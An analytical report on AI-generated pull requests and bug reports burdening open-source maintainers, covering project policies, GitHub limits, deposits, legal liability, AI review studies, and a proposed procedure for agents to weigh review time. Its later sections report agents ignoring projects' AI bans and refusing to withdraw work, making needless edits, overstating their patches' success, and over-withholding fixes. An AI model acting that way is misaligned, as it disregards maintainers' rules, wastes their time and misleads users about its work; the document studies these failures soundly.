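tldraw is a toolkit for building online whiteboards. In January 2026 its founder, Steve Ruiz, announced that the project would soon close all pull requests from outsiders automatically. Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, blames an influx of low-quality AI pull requests, but he doesn't object to AI-written code, which tldraw already accepts and which he produces himself. The analyst firm RedMonk quotes his reasoning. If writing the code is the easy part, Ruiz asks, why would he "want someone else to write it"?

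Some of the worst pull requests had started with Ruiz's own tools. He had written commands for the coding agent Claude Code that turned his hasty notes into issues, and some of those issues made no sense. Contributors gave them to their own AI tools, which wrote changes for problems that did not exist.

The invented team from earlier sections needs 15 hours a week to review 15 good submissions and another 20 hours for 40 extra ones. Closing to outside submissions could save time if its maintainers were able to make the 15 good changes themselves with an agent. At half an hour each, including checks, the changes would take seven and a half hours, and the maintainers could ignore the other 40 submissions. They would still have to find out which 15 changes users wanted.

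That is why most projects that refuse outside code still ask for bug reports. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes five projects whose maintainers use agents heavily but restrict outside code. Ladybird, a web browser, no longer accepts public pull requests. Symfony Language Tools has also disabled them, and once its maintainers understand a reported problem well enough, they direct agents to write a fix. OpenAI accepts outside code for its Codex agent by invitation only. Ghostty requires a maintainer to vouch for newcomers before their first pull request.

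In February 2026, GitHub gave maintainers a setting that disables pull requests or restricts them to a project's collaborators. Shops can similarly opt out of Google's calls without losing their other customers, but a project that restricts pull requests may lose contributors it wanted. Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* announces that the note-taking project will accept changes only from long-term contributors and close the rest without review. Someone who had contributed for a year asked in reply whether they could still contribute.

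Projects lose little code by turning away casual contributors. Rahman and colleagues summarise an older study in which these contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the changes. Robles and German worry more about who will run these projects later, because projects have long found new maintainers by reviewing strangers' work. If entry depends on an invitation, maintainers will tend to invite people like themselves, and a project that runs well on three people and their agents may have nobody to take over when one of them leaves. Users who need an unusual feature also lose the chance to make its adoption more likely by writing it themselves. Robles and German say that these effects may take years to appear, and they have no data on them yet.

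Nobody has published a measurement of reviewing hours before and after a project closed to outside contributions. But the 2025 figures from Afroz and colleagues suggest that shutting out only first-time contributors would have a limited effect, since people who had contributed before sent nearly all of the extra pull requests.

### Codeberg's ban on mostly AI-written projects

Codeberg, a German non-profit association, hosts open-source projects as an alternative to GitHub. In the summer of 2026 its members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to ban "vibe-coded" projects, meaning those made up mostly of AI-generated code. About half of the active members voted.

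The ban applies to projects hosted on Codeberg, not to contributions people send to other people's projects. A maintainer who accepts AI-written changes from others is unlikely to be affected if the project doesn't otherwise rely heavily on AI. The rule mainly limits Codeberg's costs. Codeberg describes projects with one developer and almost no users that consume as much storage and automated testing as some of its largest communities. A type of drive that once cost it €700 now costs €3,700. Maintainers benefit directly in one way, because Codeberg may also turn away users whose AI contributions violate a project's own policy.

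Enforcement will be light. Codeberg says it won't delete projects en masse or spend much effort scanning for AI-written code, and it expects to tolerate small experiments. Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, objects that he could no longer say what percentage of his recent code he wrote himself. He prefers a predictable, reasonably neutral host to one whose members can vote a project out. SourceHut (2026) has followed Codeberg, announcing on 27 August that it would change its terms after a discussion with its users.

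### How common AI policies are

Most projects with written AI rules allow AI-assisted contributions but set conditions. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched the contribution guides and policy files of the 1,000 most-starred active repositories on GitHub, where users star projects they like, and found AI policies in 118. Of these, 78% permit AI-assisted contributions, 51% require contributors to disclose them, and 74% require a human to take part. The remaining 22% discourage or forbid AI. The search found no AI policy in the other 882 projects.

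A larger count by Hora and colleagues covers 2,000 repositories and 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of its 281 policies, 83% permit or encourage AI in code and 15% forbid it. The researchers conclude that projects are not becoming more restrictive, but their figures are only loosely comparable with the earlier study's. The 22% in that study included projects that merely discourage AI, and Hora and colleagues also searched the files that projects write for coding agents.

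Repositories' AI policies are new and still changing. Hora and colleagues found 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy among the 10,000 most popular repositories. Maintainers had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half.

### What disclosure can do

A reviewer who knows that AI wrote a change can decide how closely to read it and what to look for, and the sender can disclose this in one sentence. But reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues were less willing to accept an AI's change than a human's, so contributors who admit to using AI lower their chance of acceptance. At curl, reporters soon stopped admitting that they had used it.

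Some projects try to remove the penalty for using AI. Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, requires disclosure but promises "no penalty". ClickHouse, a database, doesn't ask for disclosure because it considers AI a normal developer tool. Codeberg describes a loss of trust in which people who did their own analysis are accused of using AI, while others instruct their models to hide the signs.

Contributors who follow one project's disclosure rule can also break another's. The Kafka project suggests marking AI-assisted changes with a "Co-Authored-By" line in the change's description, while RustPython rejects that line and asks for "Assisted-by" instead. Other projects ask for disclosure only when AI wrote a "significant" part, and few define the word. Godot comes closest to a definition by presuming that any change under 15 lines is trivial.

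### What a working demonstration can do

A demonstration lets maintainers test a claim no matter who or what wrote it. Maintainers who revised their AI policies described the changes with notes such as "gate contributions on evidence, not permission". The evidence for a bug report is a script that triggers the fault, and for a pull request it is usually a test that fails without the change and passes with it. The Flink project closes pull requests whose tests "do not exercise the change", because such tests pass whether or not the code works.

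Requiring a demonstration once made reports slow to prepare. In the invented example, a sender who must spend an hour on a demonstration submits only if the chance of acceptance is above 10%, so acceptance is worth 600 minutes of work to them. If an agent writes the script in five minutes, the threshold falls to 5/600, or under 1%. A demonstration is still useful because no script can trigger a bug that doesn't exist, but the recipient has to run it and decide whether the behaviour is a fault.

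The requirement is hardest on people who notice a real problem but can't reproduce it, such as a user whose program crashes once a month. An AI tool may help them more than it helps an expert.

### Whether the rules changed anyone's behaviour

The evidence on AI policies is thin. Rahman and colleagues report that Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026) compared repositories and found that those with explicit AI policies had more disclosure, richer review discussions and different code quality. The greater disclosure suggests that contributors read the rules. However, the study shows only an association, and projects that write policies may already have had more engaged maintainers. Richer discussion may also mean more work for reviewers.

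Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures that projects say they will take against slop, but not how often projects take them. The measures included closing the pull request with little or no review (91), banning the sender (39), refusing autonomous agents (26) and giving instructions to the agents themselves (4). The llama.cpp project, whose software runs language models on ordinary computers, tells any agent without human oversight to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. Such a notice takes maintainers no further work once it is in place, but it works only if the agent reads and obeys it. The OpenClaw agent sent Matplotlib a pull request even though the project already required a human who understood the code.

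### Ways to charge the sender

Screening asks senders for information. Charging gives them something to lose if the submission wastes the recipient's time.

| Charge | What the sender may lose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Money, if the recipient rejects the submission | Only an idea for reports and pull requests; curl rejected a related plan, a fee |
| Reputation score | Standing on a platform | In use at HackerOne; GitHub plans to use similar signals |
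| Submission limit | A place in the queue | In use on GitHub since June 2026 |
| Legal liability | Damages or a penalty | In force for some automated calls; untested for reports and pull requests |

### Deposits

With a deposit of d, which the sender forfeits if the recipient rejects the submission, the sender submits when

p × b_s > c_s + (1 − p) × d

In the invented example, sender and recipient together gain if the chance of acceptance is above about 5.6%. A deposit worth 34 minutes of the sender's time would lead the sender to submit only above the same threshold. With a one-in-twenty chance of acceptance, the sender would expect to gain 30 minutes and lose about 34, and so would hold the report back. With an even chance, the sender would expect to gain 300 minutes and lose 19.

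A deposit costs people who send good submissions almost nothing. This is its advantage over a fee, but it also means a deposit would have done little to reduce the batch of 45 mostly accurate reports to curl. It would hurt people for whom the sum is large, whatever the quality of their reports. Twenty dollars is a few minutes' pay for some engineers and more than a day's pay for others. A project that kept forfeited deposits would gain by rejecting borderline work, though it could avoid this by giving the money to charity. Stenberg's objection to a fee, the work of handling payments and refunds, applies even more to deposits, because a good project would have to return most of them.

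Recipients could require computation instead of payment. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should solve a moderately hard puzzle for each email, so that sending bulk mail would take a lot of computing power. But people who can afford to run agents around the clock can probably afford to solve the puzzles too.

### Reputation

The curl project found that HackerOne's reputation scores don't deter newcomers. Ghostty goes further and blocks people who send slop, adding them to a public list that other projects may consult. Someone could therefore be blocked from several projects because of one bad submission or a mistaken entry.

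GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes plans to exempt contributors from the limits automatically if they have had a pull request merged in the project, have an old enough account or belong to the organisation. The merged pull request is the best of these signals, because a maintainer once approved the person's work. Account age is weak evidence, because an old dormant account would pass, and the accounts that flooded QEMU's bug tracker had been dormant.

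### Submission limits

On 17 June, GitHub (2026) introduced limits on open pull requests. Maintainers set how many a person without write access (the right to change the project directly) may have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit must close a pull request or have one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count towards the limit, but pull requests that an agent opens for a user do. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026), an organisation can apply one limit to all its repositories.

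A limit on open changes makes contributors choose which of their changes matter most, and it lets them send fewer when reviewers fall behind. With a limit of three, a contributor can send an average of one change a week if each review takes three weeks, or seven a week if each takes three days.

But the limit burdens careful contributors more than people who send slop. In the collection that Raskin and colleagues studied, projects closed half of the slop within hours, so those senders would have regained their slots the same day. Someone whose careful change waits three weeks for review loses a slot for three weeks. The typical slop sender had only one flagged request and would never have reached any limit. GitHub acknowledges that a limit in one repository does nothing about someone who sends pull requests to hundreds of them, and says it is exploring controls for that.

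GitHub's evidence consists of testimonials it chose, and it gives no figures for hours, waiting times or lost contributors. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an agent project, says the limit has made his team "want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid says that Homebrew, a tool for installing software, can now keep outside contributions at a level its maintainers can handle.

### Legal liability and the third party

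Under agency law, when a representative makes an authorized contract, the third party can hold the principal, the person represented, to it. The principal can also be liable if the representative wrongs a third party while carrying out instructions. American law doesn't regard software as an agent in this sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The result is similar in practice, because the submission counts as the user's own act. A Canadian tribunal took a comparable view in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

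However, a third party can recover only for a legal wrong, and taking up a stranger's time usually isn't one. A former Intel employee sent six mass emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff, and Intel sued over the working time lost. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that the emails were not a trespass to Intel's computers because they neither damaged nor impaired them. A project that publishes an address for bug reports would probably have a weaker case, since it invited the reports.

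Legislators could create a legal claim where none exists now. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act sets a fixed sum for each unlawful call, so the recipient doesn't have to prove what the lost minutes were worth. A similar rule for bug reports would need to define an unlawful report and reach senders who use invented names in other countries. It would also frighten honest researchers, some of whom already face legal threats from companies whose flaws they report. Courts have a similar penalty for lawyers, who may have to pay the other side's costs after a baseless filing, but a judge decides what is baseless, whereas in an open-source project the person who lost the time would decide.

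### Letting software review

Automation directly changes how much work review takes and requires nothing from the sender. Copilot Reviewer, which GitHub introduced in February 2025, reads a pull request, comments on particular lines and suggests corrections, but a human still decides whether to merge. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studies what happened to maintainers who started using it.

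Xu and colleagues collected about 975,000 pull requests from 3,937 repositories of mainly Python code and followed 2,591 maintainers each month from March 2024 to February 2026. Of these maintainers, 689 had Copilot review at least one pull request they handled, and 1,902 never did. Because maintainers began using Copilot review at different times, the researchers could compare how each one's work changed after the first use with how work changed over the same months among those who had not yet started. This difference-in-differences design removes fixed differences between people and trends that affect everyone.

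| Measure | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| Pull requests each maintainer reviewed | +10% |
| Review comments per pull request | +14% |
| Pull requests from human accounts | +8% |
| Pull requests from bot accounts | +5% |
| Lines added per human pull request | −14% |
| Lines added per bot pull request | +4% |
| Speed of merging, human pull requests that Copilot reviewed | +4% |
| Speed of merging, bot pull requests that Copilot reviewed | −21% |

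The last two rows come from a separate analysis comparing Copilot-reviewed pull requests with all others. "Speed" there means the chance, at any given moment, that maintainers merge an open pull request. The human pull requests jumped in the first month, then fell back and eventually dropped below the comparison group, while the bots' pull requests kept rising. Xu and colleagues conclude that AI review makes reviewing more efficient but increases the maintenance burden by attracting more code.

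The study provides little evidence about AI agents, because most of its bots follow fixed rules, for example to propose routine updates. Agents' accounts opened only 1.7% of the pull requests, and AI-written code submitted from a personal account counted as human. The slower merging of bot pull requests may also be unrelated to Copilot, because the comparison group is mostly human work and maintainers may always have left routine updates waiting longer.

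The estimated increase in workload is small for most maintainers. On the logarithmic scale the researchers use, the average maintainer handled about one and a half pull requests a month, so the 10% rise comes to one extra every four months. The number of human changes rose by 8%, but each had 14% fewer added lines, which would leave about 7% less code to read. The comments may include Copilot's own, which maintainers have to read but not write. Nobody recorded the time spent, and maintainers who expected more work may have been more likely to switch the tool on.

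Automated review can also create work. In the OneTrainer project, a contributor and Copilot Reviewer went back and forth until the change covered several unrelated things, and a maintainer had to ask for it to be split up. In an earlier study of rule-based review bots that Xu and colleagues also cite, projects merged more pull requests after adopting the bots, but maintainers and contributors talked less. Newcomers who want to learn from a person may lose the most from the reduced discussion.

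### Who should pay

Copilot Reviewer requires a subscription, so a project that uses it to cope with AI-written code may be paying a company that also sells AI coding tools. Some maintainers think the platform should bear the cost for that reason. In May 2025 GitHub began letting users create issues with Copilot. RedMonk reports that these issues appeared under the user's name, and that maintainers could not block them or tell them apart from issues the user had written. It also quotes Stefan Prodan, a maintainer of the deployment tool Flux, who wrote in a public post that platforms have "no incentive to stop it". Ruiz said his closure was temporary until GitHub offered better tools. GitHub has since added several, but each project must choose the settings and maintain the list of trusted people itself.

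The argument for charging senders is that they choose to submit, and they receive the bounty, refund or credit. GitHub follows this reasoning when it counts an agent's pull requests toward its user's limit. Requiring deposits or holding senders liable would go further, but these measures would be hardest on poor and unknown senders, and easiest to escape for people using false names.

Developers of coding agents could reduce the burden on every recipient, for example by having an agent run its own demonstration of a bug before reporting it. They also earn more when people use their agents more. But billing them would require knowing which agent produced a submission, and submitters don't disclose this reliably enough. Free software such as OpenClaw may have no company to bill.

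The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Who that is depends on the submission. For an invented bug, it is the sender or the agent's developer. No sender can know that six strangers have privately reported the same flaw, but the platform that holds all seven reports could compare them. If a company makes customers phone for refunds it owes them, the company can most cheaply avoid the call.

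The test doesn't help with correct reports of new flaws, because nobody should want to avoid receiving them. The dispute in that case is about who bears the burden of the repair. At curl it falls mostly on the maintainers, although Stenberg has asked the companies that use the software to fund more developers.

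## How an agent could count the recipient's time before it submits

In February 2026 the programmer Andrew Nesbitt fixed a bug in a popular open-source project but decided not to send the fix, because the maintainer was visibly overwhelmed by issues and pull requests. Nesbitt had spent ten years building tools that help maintainers with incoming work. He argued that even a perfect change gives the maintainer one more thing to decide, and that whoever merges it must maintain it after the sender has moved on. He left the fix on his fork, a public copy of the project's code.

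Most people who answered Nesbitt on Mastodon understood, but a couple told him to send it anyway. McQuaid (2026), of Homebrew, praised Nesbitt's account the same day and wrote that open source needs empathy more than money.

The people who disagreed with Nesbitt had a reasonable argument, because his fix worked and he expected almost nobody to find it on the fork. Suppose the review would take 40 minutes and the fix is worth 120 minutes to the project. Withholding it is then right only if this maintainer's time is worth more than three times as much as usual. It could be, because each minute an overloaded reviewer spends also delays everyone else in the queue. Whether or not he was right, Nesbitt considered the maintainer's time before he decided, and an agent could do the same by following a fixed procedure.

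### The steps of a check

1. Read the recipient's rules, and stop if they forbid the submission.
2. Search existing reports, pending changes and the project's history for the same problem.
3. Reproduce the claim on the current version.
4. Estimate how many minutes the recipient will need, including replies and later upkeep.
5. Estimate what the submission is worth to the recipient, leaving out what the user gains.
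6. Allow for other agents that may be about to send the same thing.
7. Choose the cheapest adequate route, which may be to do nothing, add a note to an existing report, send a short submission or ask the user.

Before a phone call, the same steps would include checking whether the answer is already on the company's website.

The sixth step is the hardest to carry out alone. If ten other agents are working on the same public issue and each has a one-in-ten chance of sending the same fix, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) that at least one will. An agent can't find a submission that doesn't exist yet, and copies of one model that search at the same moment will all find nothing and send the fix. An agent could wait for a random period and search again, though nobody appears to have tested this.

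### A worked example

In this invented example, a review takes 40 minutes and a new, correct fix is worth 120 minutes to the project. The chance that the fix is correct is 0.8, and the chance that someone has already reported it is 0.7. Only the project's side counts, which makes this the recipient's half of the decision rules in the first section. The expected benefit is

0.8 × (1 − 0.7) × 120 = 28.8 minutes

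This is less than the 40 minutes of review, so the agent shouldn't send the fix. If it searches, finds nothing and can lower the chance of a duplicate to 0.1, the expected benefit becomes

0.8 × (1 − 0.1) × 120 = 86.4 minutes

and it should send. The break-even chance of a duplicate is about 58%.

To cut the chance of a duplicate from 0.7 to 0.1, the search has to find about 95% of existing reports. If 70 of 100 such fixes are duplicates, the search would catch about 67 of them. The agent would send the remaining 33 fixes, of which 24 would be both new and correct. Without a search, the project would get the same 24 fixes but spend 4,000 minutes on review instead of about 1,300. A search that found only half of the existing reports would leave the chance of a duplicate at 54% and the expected benefit at 44 minutes, barely enough to justify sending. For a private security report, the agent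 can't search.

If the search finds an existing report, the agent may still have something to add. A reproducer that the report lacks might save the maintainer 20 minutes and take five to read and run. A comment that the bug affects one more user usually saves nothing.

### Whether agents read and obey the rules

Agents rarely look for a project's rules on AI. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four coding agents on 106 issues from 49 repositories with such rules. A finished change with a pull request description stood in for a real submission. In 347 runs without a reminder, the agents opened the relevant policy file 12 times.

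Some of these projects ban AI contributions, but on their own, none of the agents declined to contribute. Even when the researchers put the exact words of the ban in a file that the agents load at the start, three of the four never declined, and GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs. In another test, after the agents finished, the researchers told them which rule they had broken and asked them to correct the submission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work most often, in 7 of 30 cases, and GPT-5.5 never did. When agents had skipped required tests, the same kind of feedback got them to run the tests in at least 90% of cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that add to their work and resist instructions to undo it.

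The agents couldn't send anything, so some may have thought a prepared change was harmless. That doesn't explain why they kept it when the researchers asked them to withdraw it.

Many projects also have no rules on agent contributions. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found a stated policy in 7 of 316 repositories, although more than half had instruction files for agents. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) reports that such files mostly explain how to produce code and less often how to prepare a contribution for review. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) lists code conventions and building the software as the most common subjects. An agent that finds no rule still has to make its own estimate of the burden. Projects could make that easier by stating their usual review time in these files.

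### Whether agents can leave things alone

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the reproduction step in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They gave agents 200 real bug reports after fixing the bugs in the code, so the agents should have changed nothing except perhaps tests and documentation. Given only the bug report, the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The table shows how often two models correctly left the code alone under different instructions.

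| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking for a reproduction didn't help until the instruction also allowed the agent to do nothing, because Sonnet often changed the code even after identifying the bug as already fixed. The records of its runs show that it identified the fix in 79.5% of runs under the third instruction and 81.0% under the fourth, but left the code alone much more often under the fourth. More thinking time made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini.

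The fourth instruction also made the agents too cautious. On 150 tasks where an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug, Sonnet wrongly changed nothing in 81.3% of cases, up from 70.7% with the bug report alone. GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. An agent with this instruction would send fewer pointless fixes but would also leave more bugs unfixed.

Newer models have the same difficulty. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked three models to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Working alone, Haiku 4.5 changed the code in 64% of runs, while Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 changed it every time. When an outside checking program reported that nothing needed fixing, the models left the code unchanged in all 75 runs.

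*DoGBench* (2026) tests whether agents can tell when a code change requires new documentation. GPT-5.5 wrote 96% of the needed updates but correctly held back in only 29% of the cases that needed none. Claude Opus 4.8 held back correctly in 86% of those cases but missed a fifth of the needed updates. GLM 5.2 scored 84% and 83% on the two measures, so holding back doesn't always mean missing that many needed updates.

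### Estimating minutes and value

The agent has to estimate the 40 minutes of review in the example from the change itself. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a program on 33,707 agent pull requests to identify the fifth that drew the most reviews and comments. The program used only information available at the start, such as the number of changed lines and the file types. Given one pull request from that fifth and one from the rest, it ranked the first higher about 96% of the time, and 83% of the time in projects it had not seen before.

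In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict actual amounts and did much worse. Their models explained 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% in the time to merge. An agent could probably tell a submission that takes a lot of review from one that takes little, but not a 40-minute review from an 80-minute one. Neither study measured how long anyone spent reading.

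Value is also hard to estimate because a correct change may be unwanted. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) found that only 35.7% of the rejected agent pull requests they examined were clear failures by the agent. Constraints in the project's workflow accounted for 31.2%, and the rest were rejected for no visible reason. The 0.8 in the example is the chance that the fix is correct, so the chance that the project wants it is probably lower.

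Agents may also be far too confident that their fixes are correct. After the search in the example, sending the fix is worthwhile only if it has more than a 37% chance of being correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks and asked other copies of the same models to judge the patches.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
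|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

All three estimates are above the 37% threshold, but the true rates are below it. With the example's numbers, an agent that relied on its average estimate would send patches that took more of the project's time than they saved. Telling the judges to look for bugs lowered the overestimates by up to 15 points, but all three averages would still be above the threshold. The tasks were large, averaging 107 changed lines, so agents should do better on small fixes.

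An agent could estimate the chance that its patch will work from its track record rather than its stated confidence. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence can help rank cases but needs correction against real outcomes before it can serve as a probability. If 35 of an agent's last 100 similar patches worked, it should use 0.35 as the probability for the new patch, however good that patch looks.

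### Making a submission shorter

If the agent decides to send something, it can still reduce the time the recipient spends on it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) recommends attaching a "confidence card" to each pull request that lists the plan, the main assumptions, the alternatives considered and the known edge cases. Pull requests that reviewers rejected for poor design often didn't explain the reasons for the design, which the card would supply.

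Bennée asks people who report QEMU bugs to focus on the parts they use, leave out speculation about causes, and replace elaborate test programs with tests written in the project's own testing framework. He also suggests proposing a patch, because it often explains the problem better than the text does. If the patch turns into a redesign of the whole program, the model has probably misunderstood how the program works.

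### Filters, limits and training

Google has tested a filter on the sender's side. In *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), an agent made 20 attempts at fixing each of 174 bugs that people had reported in Google's own code. One model predicted from the bug report whether the agent would succeed. For bugs that passed this step, another model described what a correct fix should do and judged each patch against that description. The strictest settings kept only the patches with the highest scores.

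The first three columns below show their results. The last two are rough calculations that assume one patch per bug and use the example's figures of 40 minutes for a review and 120 minutes gained from a working fix.

| Filter | Bugs with a patch to review | Share of patches that work | Working fixes | Net minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | −4,600 |
| Prediction from the bug report | 39 | 21% | 8 | −580 |
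| Prediction and judgement of the patch | 33 | 29% | 10 | −170 |
| The same, top quarter of scores only | 25 | 35% | 9 | +50 |
| The same, top tenth of scores only | 12 | 53% | 6 | +280 |

Under these assumptions, reviewing is worth the time only when more than a third of the patches work. The two strictest filters reach that rate, but they also discard more than half of the fixes that an unfiltered agent would have delivered. If a fix were worth ten hours, showing every patch would be best. Cambronero and colleagues leave weighing review time against the value of a fix to future work.

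The cut-offs in the last two rows work like a limit on submissions, except that the sender applies it and sends the best work first. GitHub's limits on open pull requests let the contributor choose which work to send.

No published training method appears to penalise a model for using up a reviewer's time. The nearest relative is in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a coding model. The developers penalise long work so that users get quick answers to easy requests. For work of length x, the penalty is

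C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, work of length 24 costs 8 and work of length 48 costs 12. Each extra step costs less than the one before, which suits a user who hardly notices a few more seconds during a long task.

It would be a poor way to penalize review time, however. Two separate 24-minute changes would receive a total penalty of 16, while one 48-minute change that combined them would receive 12. The model would learn to bundle unrelated changes, which makes them harder to review. A penalty proportional to the minutes would avoid this, but developers would first need a way to measure the minutes. Yang and colleagues propose a simpler step, rewarding agents for declining work that a project doesn't accept, but they haven't tried it.

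### Users, competitors and withheld vulnerabilities

Users can override the check without meaning to. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, both models held back less often when the prompt told them to edit the code, and "fix this and open a pull request" is an ordinary request.

A user's deliberate override of an estimate can be reasonable, for example when the user knows that the maintainer has asked for the fix. But the user has no authority to waive the project's ban, so the agent should report the ban and stop. Yang and colleagues advise projects to enforce bans themselves, for instance with an automatic check that blocks merging, rather than rely on agents stopping.

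Agents that hold back submissions may also lose customers, because customers see the pull requests an agent opens but not the time it saves maintainers. Google has a reason to filter patches because its own developers read them, while a company that sells agents to the public doesn't pay the maintainers who receive the results. Tests like *DoGBench* could help by giving restraint a score that customers can see. Limits on open pull requests may help too, because a wasted submission would then use up part of the customer's limit.

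Holding back does the most harm when the agent has found a real vulnerability. The 120 minutes in the example count only the benefit to the project, but a vulnerability also threatens everyone who uses the software. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that the flaw is real and a 70% chance that someone has already reported it, sending the report is worthwhile if reporting a new, real flaw saves more than 40 / (0.05 × 0.3), or about 2,700 minutes. That is about 44 hours across all the software's users, and reporting a serious flaw in a widely used program easily saves more than that.

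Anyone with an invented report could make the same argument, because the result depends on how serious the sender says the flaw is. A sensible rule would be to base severity on a working demonstration and never silently drop a suspected vulnerability. If the agent can reproduce the flaw, it would prepare a short private report. Otherwise, it would tell the user what it saw and what it couldn't confirm, and let the user decide. Leaving a fix on a public fork, as Nesbitt did with an ordinary bug, would point attackers to the flaw.

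### An experiment on stated and applied costs

An agent may correctly estimate that a review takes 40 minutes without letting that affect what it does. An experiment could test for this with about 300 prepared submissions to private copies of real projects. Some would contain new and correct fixes, and others would be wrong, duplicates, or reports of bugs that an earlier patch had only partly fixed. A few would describe real vulnerabilities. Experienced maintainers would time their reviews of every submission, which would also provide the review times that public records lack.

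An agent would first estimate the review time and the chance of acceptance for each submission. In a separate session, another copy of the same agent would receive a user's request and the prepared submission, and choose one of the four routes. The researchers would need to observe this choice rather than infer it from the estimates, because in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents' statements about their responsibility had little connection with how far they compromised with a partner.

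Each run would use one of four versions, chosen at random:

- The instructions don't mention review time.
- The agent must state its own estimate of the review time just before it chooses.
- The project's page gives the review time, which the researchers set at 5, 40 or 240 minutes.
- The page gives the same figure, and the instructions ask the agent to weigh it and say that sending nothing is an acceptable result.

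The researchers would then fit the chance of sending to

P(send) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βB − γc))

where B is the user's expected benefit in minutes and c is the recipient's review time. Both need to vary between submissions. The ratio γ/β estimates the weight that the agent gives to the recipient's minutes compared with the user's. If an agent's estimates are accurate but γ is close to zero in the first version, the agent can state the cost and doesn't apply it. A higher γ in the second version would suggest that the agent cared about review time but hadn't thought of it, which is one of the rival explanations discussed earlier. If γ rises only in the fourth version, the agent is probably following the instruction.

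Some runs should replace the review time with an irrelevant figure, such as the project's number in a list. If agents also submit less often when this figure is large, they may be reacting to any prominent number. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the submission rate from 60% to 50% would require nearly 400 independent runs of each version, and more if runs on the same submission tend to have the same outcome.

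The score should subtract the value of everything the agent wrongly withheld. Otherwise an agent that never sends anything would get the top score for saving review time, despite withholding every real vulnerability it found.
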